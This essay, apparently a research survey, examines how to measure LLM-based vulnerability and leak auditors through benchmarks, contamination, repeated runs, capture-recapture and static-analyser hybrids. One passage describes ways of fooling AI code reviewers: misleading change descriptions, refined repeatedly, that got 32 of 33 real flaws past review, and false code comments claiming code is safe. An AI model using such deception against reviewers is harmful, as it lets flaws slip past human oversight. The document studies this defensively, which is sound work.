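A perfect score on a small test still rules out some explanations. Someone flipping a coin would classify all 16 of LLM-IFT's designs correctly once in 65,536 attempts, so GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were not guessing. They also passed the clean designs, so they weren't flagging everything. Whatever they relied on separated the leaking designs in this set from the clean ones. Even one genuine detection shows that a method can find that kind of leak, which may be reason enough to try it as an additional bug finder.

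Small tests can also show that one method beats another on the same cases. DeepSeek V3 went from 10 correct verdicts to 16 when LLM-IFT split the designs into modules. If both versions received the same designs, six verdicts changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way. If the split made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The improvement is probably real, although the inferred errors suggest that it came from fewer false alarms.

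Detecting smaller differences between auditors requires larger tests. MacDonald and colleagues compared their auditor with simpler ones, each a single agent using the same model, on the 34 bugs in Caliptra. With Gemini 4 Argon, their auditor found 17 bugs and the best simpler one found 12. Even if the 17 included all of the 12, the auditors would differ on only five bugs, and if they were equally good, all five would favor the same one by chance about 6% of the time.

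A comparison also has to count false alarms. With the method of Hasan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro found every flaw it had found without it, plus seven more, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But the method gives the model up to ten suspected weaknesses per design to confirm or reject, and all 14 designs tested had a flaw, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "yes" would also have scored higher. The dataset includes a corrected version of every design, so Hasan and colleagues could have measured false alarms by running the models on those too, but they report no false-alarm rate.

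## Do known vulnerabilities represent the unknown ones?

An auditor that finds all of 299 known leaks has a miss rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence, but only if later leaks resemble those 299, and there are good reasons to expect they won't. A list of known vulnerabilities leaves out whatever earlier methods couldn't find. People who plant flaws for a test tend to plant recognisable ones. A public flaw may have appeared in the model's training data, and someone who hides a leak on purpose will avoid the patterns that auditors catch.

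### What earlier methods could find

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 50 shallow and 50 deep. Earlier methods found 90% of the shallow ones and 10% of the deep ones, so 45 shallow flaws and five deep ones are known. A new auditor finds 95% of shallow flaws and 30% of deep ones. On average it will find 88.5% of the known flaws but only 36.5% of the unknown ones, most of which are deep. A longer list of known flaws from the same methods would give the same 88.5% with narrower error bars.

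Something like this may have happened with RepoAudit. In the test by Guo and colleagues, the original version found all 21 previously reported bugs but missed at least six of the 46 that RepoAudit found with newer models. The list of reported bugs therefore left out at least 25, and the original version found at most 76% of those. If six misses fell at random among the 46 bugs, all six would be among the 25 unlisted ones only about 2% of the time.

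Even software that many people have inspected contains unlisted flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that Anthropic tried four ways of finding logic bugs with AI and found new ones in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler. Any earlier measurement of an auditor's recall on those projects' known flaws would have missed these bugs.

### Planted flaws

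Planting flaws avoids this bias, because the person who planted them has a complete list. But planted flaws are often easy to recognise. The trigger 0xDEADC0DE, used in the example circuit and in one of the LLM-IFT test designs, stands out because it reads as "dead code". A leak triggered by 0x3A91C7E4 would work just as well without standing out. In the Juliet test suite, function names contain the words "good" and "bad".

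The triggers also tend to be simple. In the example circuit, a single line contains the trigger, the key and the output. A more careful designer could have one module add up the last three inputs, another compare the sum with a constant, and a third choose what to output. The line that outputs the key bit would then depend only on a control signal with an ordinary name such as `mode_sel`.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) says that early studies trained detectors on synthetic collections such as Juliet, which don't reflect how complicated flaws in real code can be.

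### Flaws in the training data

Public flaws come with descriptions, discussions and patches, all of which may be in a language model's training data. The model can then recognise the code without analysing it. If GPT-4o recognised four of the eight leaks in the LLM-IFT test this way, only the other four tested its analysis, and the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 31% to 53%.

Ding and colleagues measured a simpler version of the problem in datasets that researchers use to both train and test detectors. In one dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test portion were exact copies, apart from spacing, of functions in the training portion. Researchers also usually split such datasets at random, so a detector could train on newer code and then be tested on older code.

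Ding and colleagues built a replacement called PrimeVul, which has no such copies, more accurate labels, and test functions that are newer than the training ones. StarCoder2, a code model, had an F1 score of 68% on an older dataset called BigVul but only 3% on PrimeVul. Copies can explain only part of that drop, because BigVul also has many wrong labels. In a manual check, only a quarter of the functions it labels vulnerable were actually vulnerable. BigVul labels every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, even if the fix only changed the function's spacing.

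### A designer who studies the auditor

Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, the designer of a hardware Trojan is trying to get it past the auditor. The designer can run the auditor on one draft after another until it reports no leak. If the auditor misses 2% of leaks and each draft is an independent attempt, this takes 50 drafts on average. The leak in the finished chip is then one the auditor missed, however well it did on the test of known vulnerabilities.

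*Trusting the Tool* reviews several attempts to mislead LLM reviewers. In one, Alexopoulos and colleagues got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past production review systems by attaching misleading descriptions to code changes and repeatedly refining them, though cruder descriptions could backfire by arousing suspicion. In another, researchers hid flaws from LLM detectors with code comments that falsely claimed the code was safe. Thornton, however, found that such comments had no significant effect on frontier models on a benchmark of 100 samples. That result may not hold against an attacker who revises the comments after every failure.

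### A test on 265 known vulnerabilities

Changing the test cases can greatly change an auditor's score. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 auditors on 265 known vulnerabilities from real C/C++ and Java projects. Each auditor looked only for the kinds of flaw it supports.

Five of the auditors were specialised LLM tools, including RepoAudit and KNighter. KNighter uses a model to turn an earlier bug fix into a program that searches for similar bugs. Two were general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both without Internet search. The other four were traditional static analysers: CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer.

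The table shows how many of the 110 C/C++ flaws each auditor found. RepoAudit and KNighter used GPT-5.4.

| Auditor | Memory leaks (of 50) | Uses of freed memory (of 25) | Null pointer bugs (of 35) | Total (of 110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34 | 10 | 22 | 66 |
| Claude Code | 40 | 9 | 16 | 65 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| RepoAudit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| KNighter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
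| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Codex and Claude Code averaged about 60% recall. RepoAudit found two flaws, and none when it used the model from its original test. It had detected all 21 bugs in that test. If those bugs had been a random sample of the ones it would meet later, that result would have put an upper limit of 13% on its miss rate, but on these projects its miss rate was 98%. Both tests covered the same kinds of bug, but in different code. The original test included only four known bugs from the Linux kernel, each contained in a single function.

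Li and colleagues traced most of the misses to two causes. In some cases, the auditor had not identified what one of the project's own functions did, such as allocating memory. In others, it had identified the function but never examined the place where the code called it. These causes account for all 108 of RepoAudit's misses, 97 of KNighter's 110, 40 of Codex's 44 and 40 of Claude Code's 45.

One of the memory leaks is in a file of more than 17,000 lines. A function there allocates memory with `nlmsg_new` and, under one condition, returns early without releasing it. Codex and Claude Code both searched the code for functions that allocate memory, but neither picked out `nlmsg_new`, so neither noticed the missing release. Claude Code missed another leak, in the image-processing software ImageMagick, by reasoning badly about code it had found. It judged an early return safe because the memory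 is released further down, but the function never reaches that release when it returns early.

To see how much the missing knowledge mattered, Li and colleagues gave four auditors a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory, and repeated the test on the 50 memory leaks:

| Auditor | Recall without the list | Recall with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
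| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |
| RepoAudit | 0% | 48% |

A developer can write such a list without knowing where the leaks are, so an ordinary audit could benefit too. The gain might be smaller, because a developer could leave out the one function that matters, whereas Li and colleagues describe their lists as perfect. Even with the list, RepoAudit missed 26 leaks, mainly because the model's descriptions of paths through the code were incomplete or in a form the rest of the tool couldn't read.

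The flaws that Codex and Claude Code missed also tended to be in larger files. If earlier auditors missed more flaws in large files too, the undiscovered flaws are concentrated there, and the agents' recall on them is probably lower than 60%.

On the 155 Java flaws, Claude Code found 82% and Codex 64%. CodeQL found 14%, SpotBugs 15%, and Semgrep 7% of the 105 it could look for. The specialised LLM tools varied widely. INFERROI, which looks only for resource leaks, such as files that a program opens and never closes, found 33 of 50. LLMDFA found one of 39, mostly because its model misidentified which functions were sources and sinks. IRIS found 33 of 105 with GPT-5.4 and 43 with the much older GPT-4, but it raised far fewer false alarms with GPT-5.4.

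The results behind these averages vary widely by kind of flaw. Codex found 39 of the 50 unclosed resources but only two of the 11 command injections, the kind of flaw in the earlier `nslookup` page. With so few cases, its true recall on command injections could be anywhere from 5% to 48%. The mix of flaws can also determine which auditor finds more, since Claude Code found more of the C/C++ memory leaks and Codex found more of the null pointer bugs. Someone who doesn't know which kinds of flaw a program contains can't tell which of these results applies to it.

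The numbers are also uncertain. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once and took the C/C++ flaws from the projects with the most known cases, to avoid building many different projects. They can't rule out that the models had seen some of the flaws in training, though they found no sign in the agents' logs that a model relied on a published description or patch. If memory did help, recall on unfamiliar flaws would be lower. Newer models than the two they tested are available and may do better.

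Li and colleagues also ran the auditors on current versions of 24 projects and modules. Codex raised 44 warnings, of which 35 appeared to be real, and Claude Code raised 131, of which 28 appeared to be real. Codex judged which warnings were real, including its own. Human reviewers checked a sample of its verdicts across all the tools and agreed with 94% of the sample. No list of flaws exists for this code, so nobody knows how many the two agents missed.

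### A flaw that nobody had published

In 2026, Eddie Zhang tested several auditors on phpIPAM, a web application for managing IP addresses (PentesterLab, 2026). It had a flaw with no public record, advisory or patch at the time, so the auditors could not have memorised the answer. According to MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), the official record published in July, a user with access to the application's programming interface can make the server run any PHP file on its disk. This is a flow violation, in which text from the user determines which program file the server loads.

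Semgrep missed the flaw, and so did Strix, an autonomous security-testing agent, after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Frontier models found it in some runs but not in others. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, using 120 million tokens and a simple program that made it review the repository file by file. Almost every model Zhang tried recognised the flaw when the review reached the right file. PentesterLab concludes that the difference came from how much of the code the auditor covered, and that the local model wasn't necessarily smarter.

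This fits what Li and colleagues found about code that the agents never examined. But it is only one flaw, and a model could recognise it from a single file. A file-by-file review might do worse on a bug like the one in `field2json`, where one function returns a null and another uses it, if those functions were in different files.

*Needles and haystacks*, a post by the company behind the Semgrep analyser, argues that finding a known vulnerability means little unless we also know how many false alarms came with it and how well the technique generalises. There is some evidence that Zhang's program generalises, since it later found a previously unknown command injection in another project, myVesta, within eight hours. The number of false alarms matters especially in a file-by-file review, because a model that reports something in every file will also report something in the vulnerable one.

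### Why the fixed version belongs in the test

A test can detect this kind of indiscriminate flagging by including clean code that looks almost the same as the vulnerable code. PrimeVul does this with pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and the same function after the developers fixed it. An auditor gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and passes the fixed one. For this reason, *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses these pairs as a common test for several detectors.

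An auditor that flags everything has 100% recall and gets no pairs right. One that flags each function at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. To exceed 25%, an auditor has to respond to the difference between the two versions.

The example circuit shows what such a pair can reveal. One possible repair keeps the exception but outputs a constant:

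`y = (x == 0xDEADC0DE) ? 0 : x + 1`

The key no longer appears, so nothing leaks. An auditor that flagged the original because of the strange constant will also flag this version and fail the pair. On a test with only leaking circuits, it would look as good as an auditor that traced the key to the output.

When Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4 on such pairs in 2024, it did no better than random guessing, even when it reasoned step by step. In a pilot for *Trusting the Tool*, a newer model, deepseek-chat, judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 20% of the time. When asked to reconsider its verdicts, the model got nine pairs right. It changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes turned a correct verdict on a fixed function into a false alarm.

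These results come from testing functions in isolation, and a coding agent that can look up the surrounding code may do better. Some of the labels are also wrong. In a manual check of the functions that PrimeVul labels vulnerable, 86% to 92% of the labels were right, depending on the labelling method, so an auditor that made no mistakes would appear to miss about one flaw in ten.

### What a stronger test would contain

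One remedy for contamination is to use flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Clauday's *N-Day-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this and adds new flaws every month. A model has 24 shell commands to explore the vulnerable code before it writes a report. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 84%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69%. The test has to block Internet access, because an auditor could otherwise look these flaws up. Li and colleagues add that a new version of a program can contain old code, and that a developer's stated cutoff date doesn't guarantee that later material stayed out of the training data. Using recent flaws also doesn't remove the selection bias, because the benchmark still includes only flaws that somebody found.

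Outsiders can plant kinds of flaws that no earlier method would have found. They should use names that fit the project, spread each flaw over several files and avoid obvious constants. If they also see the auditor's results and get to try again, the test begins to measure how the auditor would fare against a malicious designer. The result still depends on how inventive the outsiders are, and the mix of flaws in the test may not match the mix in real code. The program may also have flaws that the outsiders didn't plant, so a reported flaw that isn't on their list could still be real.

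Each flaw should come with a fixed version of the code, which for a planted flaw is the original. But a fix removes one flaw and may leave others, so a report on the fixed version isn't always a false alarm. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares the two versions in 3,789 PrimeVul pairs to study how much risk may remain after a fix. Pairs contain a far higher share of vulnerable code than ordinary programs do. Ding and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure, an auditor's miss rate when it is tuned to flag no more than, say, 0.5% of clean functions. In a program with 10,000 clean functions, that would still allow 50 false alarms.

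None of these cases comes with a complete list of violations, but for small hardware designs a model checker can provide one. For each source and sink, it either proves that no violation exists or returns two runs that show one. A program could generate the designs by making random changes to clean ones. Some would leak in ways that nobody had thought to plant, and others would look suspicious but be harmless, like the circuit that computes `k[0] ^ k[0]`. The model checker would identify which designs leak without relying on what earlier auditors could find.

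A test like this measures both misses and false alarms exactly if the model checker is correct and the policy marks the right data as secret. It covers only violations of a written policy, so it has no cases like the missing permission check in the payments service. The model checker also won't finish on some designs, and leaving those out could make the test easier. The most serious limitation is the size of the designs. The coding agents in the study by Li and colleagues did worst on flaws in large files, so an auditor that finds every violation in designs of 500 lines may still miss many in a file of 17,000 lines.

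## Can repeated audits show that nothing is left?

A test on known flaws can't show whether the unknown ones are similar. Developers can avoid this problem by auditing the program itself repeatedly, fixing what each audit finds, until the audits find nothing. Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, is a good case to examine because several AI models audited it in 2026 and Mozilla published many of the results. Most of its flaws are memory errors rather than flow violations, but the same reasoning applies to what repeated audits can prove.

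### Firefox in 2026

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox for two weeks. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that it found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for another 271 vulnerabilities that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had identified, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more that nobody had known about. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), Mozilla rated all 81 high severity, and the model also showed that 30 known issues were worse than people had thought.

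Firefox was still far from clean after the February audit. Some of the flaws Mozilla fixed in the spring had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. But the three numbers don't measure how much each model missed, because too much else changed between the audits.

The audits differed in scope. Anthropic's researchers started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and later moved on to other areas, scanning nearly 6,000 C++ files in all. Mozilla chose its own targets for the later scans. The tools also differed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May, describes a pipeline that lets a model write and run test cases to check suspected vulnerabilities. Mozilla first tried the pipeline with an older model, Opus 4.6, and found many unknown vulnerabilities, so the 22 from February were not the most that Opus 4.6 could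 find. The audits probably also used different amounts of computing.

Firefox also kept changing. Since September, Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks, as OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) notes. Some of the 81 flaws GPT-6 Cyber found may be in code that didn't exist in April, in which case Mythos Preview can't have missed them. Mozilla could settle this by tracing each flaw to the change that introduced it.

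Counts of published vulnerabilities are even harder to compare. Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Mozilla's advisory for this version credits OpenAI, so some of the 81 are probably among the 167. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs under three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. The same 316 bugs would produce about a hundred times as many entries today.

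Mozilla's figures for April give a better idea of what one model leaves for other methods. It fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025:

| How the bug came to light | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
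| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

(Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Mozilla says only that the three middle groups are roughly equal and add up to 111.)

About 115 of the 423 bugs (27%) came from sources other than Mythos Preview. That doesn't prove that Mythos Preview would have missed them. It may never have examined that code, a fuzzer may have found the bugs first, and some of the outside reporters may have used AI. But other methods were still finding bugs in the same month as the largest set of bugs found by a single model.

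### Mozilla's case for optimism

In April, Mozilla argued that defenders can now win outright. Attackers have long had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert work looking for it, while defenders had to protect all the code with tools that couldn't cover it all. Fuzzing reaches some parts of the code much better than others, and few experts can find the remaining bugs by reading the source. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview is as good as those experts, and says it knows of no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and the model can't. Defenders can now find, with little effort, flaws that used to take attackers months to find, and they only have to fix each one once.

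Mozilla doesn't expect better models to keep finding stranger flaws in Firefox indefinitely. It hasn't seen a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it expects this to continue because Firefox's modular design, which is meant to let people reason about whether the code is correct, limits how complicated its bugs can be. Mozilla considers the defects finite and foresees "a world where we can finally find them all". But it adds in a footnote that if AI-written code becomes too complicated for people to understand, bugs could grow more complicated at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

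Developers can also remove flaws that nobody has found yet, without tracking down each one. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier around the process that runs a web page, several times by tampering with prototypes, which are objects that other JavaScript objects inherit from. Mozilla responded by freezing these prototypes by default. When it later read the models' logs, it found many attempts to escape this way that the change had blocked.

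I think most of this is right, but it doesn't explain how Mozilla would know when it had found the last flaw.

Two weeks after the April post, Mozilla wrote, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox". Its scans still focused on selected files and functions. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer reported that Mozilla was still using frontier models to find security bugs. The next day, a week after Firefox 159 came out, Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) announced a fix for another high-impact flaw, in the page layout code.

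None of this contradicts the April post, which said that the work wasn't finished. But a finite number of flaws can still include some that nobody finds. Mozilla's observation that humans could have found every bug so far covers only bugs that somebody did find, so it would miss any that are beyond both people and models. A bug that humans could find can also go unnoticed for a long time, as the 20-year-old flaw did.

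### Why discoveries dry up

It is natural to keep auditing until new flaws stop appearing, and then conclude that few are left. Whether that works depends on how the chance of discovery varies from flaw to flaw. Let p be the chance that one run of an auditor finds a particular flaw. If the runs are independent,

**chance that at least one of k runs finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.**

If an auditor finds a flaw in 30% of runs, the chance that it finds the flaw at least once in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Repetition therefore makes a mediocre auditor good at finding flaws of this kind. But if the chance of finding a flaw in each run is zero, for instance because the auditor never opens the right file, it remains zero after any number of runs.

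Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The auditor finds each of the first 50 in 30% of runs and never finds any of the other 50. On average, a series of runs goes like this:

| Run | New flaws in this run | Found so far | Still in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 85 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 25.5 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

By the twentieth run, discoveries have almost stopped, but half the flaws remain. A second program that has only the 50 findable flaws would produce the same numbers in the second and third columns. Someone who sees only the discoveries can't tell the two programs apart, no matter how many more runs they do.

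Real flaws don't divide so neatly, and some have a small but positive p. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) mentions a vulnerability that a model reported in only 8% of runs. Ten runs would find a flaw like that 57% of the time, and it would take 36 runs to reach 95%. For a flaw reported in 1% of runs, it would take 299. If a program has many such flaws, most runs may add nothing for a long time, even though further runs would eventually find more.

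A series of empty reports supports a limited conclusion about any one flaw. If the auditor finds a flaw in at least 26% of runs, ten runs would all miss it less than 5% of the time. But if there are 50 flaws, and the auditor finds each in 30% of runs, the chance that ten runs find all of them is only 24%. Twenty runs would raise it to 96%.

### How much do runs vary?

The best evidence on repeated runs comes from Semgrep and Snyk. Both companies sell scanners, so they benefit if readers conclude that a language model isn't enough by itself.

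In its 2025 test, Semgrep ran Claude Code three times on the same web application with the same prompt, looking for places where users could reach other people's data. The runs reported 3, 6 and 11 findings, with only partial overlap. Semgrep concluded that a single run could give a false sense of security. It also noticed that when it kept repeating a prompt, the answers "eventually circled back to the same findings", as one would expect from the table above. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, which is now several generations old.

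Snyk (2026) ran a larger test, with five configurations of newer Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each. It compared the results with 44 findings from its own scanner. When a configuration found one of these, it usually found it in every run; 134 of 158 such matches appeared in all five. The models' other reports were much less stable. Of 161 reports that weren't on the scanner's list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five.

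These one-off reports make it possible to estimate what a sixth run would add. If there were still about 80 of them after six runs, and each run was equally likely to be the source, the sixth would account for about 13. The models had therefore not run out of new things to report. (Many of those reports may be false alarms, since Snyk didn't confirm them all.)

The models had largely stopped finding new flaws from the scanner's list, although they had not found all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 of the scanner's findings in each of its five runs, but its average recall on the list was only 68%. At high effort, the same model was equally consistent on the largest project, where it missed every path-traversal finding in all five runs. Path traversal is a flow violation in which a user's text determines which file a program opens or deletes.

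Repeated runs can also agree on a flaw that doesn't exist. One project builds a database command from a visitor's text and passes it to a function called `dbQuery`. Despite its name, the function only writes the command to a log and returns an empty list, yet all 25 runs on that project reported a database attack that can't happen. On another project, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that is probably real and that Snyk's scanner had missed. The scanner always gives the same output for the same code, so running it again would never have found the flaw.

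### Would a different auditor help?

If repetition stops helping, one can change the auditor. In April 2026, Semgrep tested five models on two flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, one in the operating system OpenBSD and one in FreeBSD. Each model received the whole file that contained the flaw, and the prompt told it to find the vulnerability. Semgrep did this eight times per model and flaw. The table shows in how many of the eight runs the model named the right function anywhere in its answer:

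| Model | OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 |

Even this measure is generous, because most of the successful runs put a different, incorrect finding first, and no run described either flaw completely. A few runs returned nothing, including one of Gemini's on OpenBSD.

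Eight runs of Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD file would have shown no sign of the flaw, while a single run of Qwen would have pointed to the right function. Semgrep sensibly concludes that using several models matters more than people might expect.

Eight misses don't show that a model could never find the flaw. If Opus 4.6 had a 30% chance of finding it in each run, it would miss eight times in a row about 6% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would do so about 66% of the time. Opus 4.6 did recognize the flaw when Semgrep showed it only the vulnerable function, identifying at least two of the flaw's three components in all eight runs. Its difficulty was picking out that function from a whole file. Gemini missed the flaw in all eight runs even when shown only that function.

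Narrowing the input therefore helped one model where repetition had not, but did not help the other. An auditor who doesn't know where the flaw is would have to review every function this way, with the same drawbacks as the file-by-file review of phpIPAM.

Different models can also miss the same vulnerabilities, since they learn from much of the same public code and often receive the same prompts. In the study by Hu and colleagues, all six models judged the same 37 vulnerable functions safe, so six clean reports on one of those functions would offer no more protection than a single report.

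People can catch some of what models miss. The security company zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditor for cryptographic code, admits in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that its AI tools missed bugs its team later found. It recommends repeating audits of critical systems with a different team or method. It also considers most three-year-old audits nearly worthless, even for code that hasn't changed, because methods for finding flaws have improved so much. The Firefox audits are consistent with that view, although their results could reflect greater effort as well as better models.

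### Estimating what nobody found

Two auditors' reports can also provide an estimate of how many flaws both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

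Suppose one auditor finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The second auditor found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the flaws in the program, its 30 flaws imply a total of 60. In general,

**estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both.**

Together the auditors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain unseen. Chance alone makes this estimate rough. If the true total is 60, the overlap could easily be 16 or 24 instead of 20, and the estimated total would be 75 or 50.

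A more serious problem is the assumption that the second auditor does as well on the flaws the first one missed as on the ones it found. Tests on known vulnerabilities rely on the same kind of assumption, and here the first auditor's list is the test set. The assumption fails when the auditors share blind spots. Suppose the program has 100 flaws, and 40 of them are invisible to both auditors. Of the 60 visible ones, the first auditor finds 40 and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 60 flaws in total. The auditors have found 50 between them, so the estimate implies that 10 remain unseen, when 50 do.

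Even partial blind spots can make the formula underestimate the number of flaws. Suppose there are 50 easy flaws, which each of two auditors finds 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each auditor finds 45 flaws, and 32.5 of these, mostly easy ones, are found by both. The formula gives an estimated total of 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. Together the auditors have found 57 or 58, so the estimate implies that about five remain, but the actual number is 42 or 43.

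To see why the error goes in this direction, write a and b for the chances that the two auditors find a given flaw, and N for the true number of flaws. With large numbers of flaws, the estimate comes out close to

**N × (average of a × average of b) / (average of a × b).**

If the same flaws tend to be easy for both auditors, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if each auditor tends to find the flaws the other misses, as Opus 4.6 and Qwen did with Semgrep's two flaws. False alarms can also make it too high. If each list in the first example included ten false alarms that the other didn't, the formula would give 50 × 40 / 20, or 100. When reports are as unstable as the extra ones in Snyk's test, someone has to remove the false alarms before doing the calculation.

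Using the same model twice is the worst choice for capture-recapture, because it has the same blind spots both times. Any two of the medium-effort Opus 4.6 runs in Snyk's test matched the same 25 findings on the scanner's list. The formula gives 25 × 25 / 25 = 25, which suggests that nothing on the list was left to find, although the model missed about a third of it on average. People most want to interpret clean reports, but for two of them the formula gives 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined, so it can't estimate how many flaws remain.

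The published Firefox numbers don't allow an estimate either. Mozilla fixes flaws as it learns about them, so a later auditor can't find them again, and there is no overlap to count. Someone could get an overlap by running GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox 149 and counting how many of the 271 flaws fixed in the next version it finds. But the fixes have been public since April, so the model might find some of the flaws only because the fixes were in its training data, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate. Even without that problem, the estimate would leave out any flaws that neither model can find.

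## Does adding a static analyser make an LLM audit sound?

Repeating an audit can't reveal a flaw that the model never notices. A static analyser might, because it applies the same rules to all the code. Many tools now combine a model with an analyser, but the combination is sound only if the analyser is sound and no decision by the model can hide a violation that the analyser would have reported. Three common designs fail the second condition because the model tells the analyser where to look, dismisses some of its alarms, or reads its notes and gives the verdict itself.

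### When the model names the sources and sinks

An analyser that follows data through a program needs a list of sources and sinks. CodeQL comes with hand-written lists for more than 360 Java library modules, but many projects use other libraries or have entry points of their own. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, use a language model to fill the gap. (IRIS was one of the tools in the earlier test on 265 known vulnerabilities.)

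CodeQL first collects candidates, which are functions that the project calls or offers to other programs. The model labels those that could be sources or sinks for one kind of flaw, such as command injection. CodeQL then searches for paths between them, and finally the model judges which paths are real flaws. If S is the set of labelled sources and T the set of labelled sinks, the search returns

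**{(s, t) : s ∈ S, t ∈ T, and an unsanitised path leads from s to t},**

where "unsanitised" means that nothing on the path makes the data safe. If the model leaves a real source out of S, no pair that starts there can appear, however well CodeQL follows the data.

IRIS found a flaw in cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules. A user's text enters through the function `isValid`. If the text isn't a valid schedule, the library puts it into an error message and passes the message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, which can run commands in the message. CodeQL alone misses this flaw because of gaps in its lists. IRIS finds it because the model labels `isValid` as a source and `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate` as a sink. If the model had labelled only `isValid`, the path would have had no sink, and CodeQL would have reported nothing, just as it does for clean code.

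With GPT-4, IRIS found 55 of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. Li and colleagues also tried replacing one or both of the model's lists with CodeQL's:

| Sources from | Sinks from | Vulnerabilities found (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | CodeQL | 27 |
| GPT-4 | CodeQL | 36 |
| CodeQL | GPT-4 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 55 |

The labels clearly matter, and GPT-4's are incomplete. It recognised 87% of the sinks on CodeQL's own list. If it also recognised 87% of the sources, and the two kinds of omission were unrelated, only 76% of flows would have both ends labelled. (Its measured share for sources was lower, but CodeQL's list of sources is deliberately broad.)

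An unnecessary label does less damage than a missing one, because it only adds paths for someone to examine. Several of the smaller models labelled too much, and Li and colleagues argue that this can help because it covers functions missing from CodeQL's lists. A tool could label every candidate, so that no omission by the model would cause a miss, but it would raise too many alarms for its users to check. CodeQL proposed about 230,000 candidates across the benchmark, and GPT-4 labelled 3.4% of them as sources. To find omitted sources, someone would have to check the other 97%.

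Even perfect labels wouldn't make IRIS sound, because CodeQL itself misses some flows. In one flaw that IRIS missed, the attacker's data determines whether the program reaches a command that shuts it down. This is an implicit flow, so there was no path of copied data for CodeQL to follow. CodeQL also loses track of data that a program writes to a temporary file and later reads back.

### When the model dismisses alarms

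In the cron-utils case, CodeQL returned eight paths and GPT-4 dismissed five as false alarms. It kept the real flaw, although it added that "it's speculative to confirm vulnerability solely based on this dataflow". If the model attributes a false alarm to the path's source, IRIS can discard other paths from that source without asking the model about them, to save calls.

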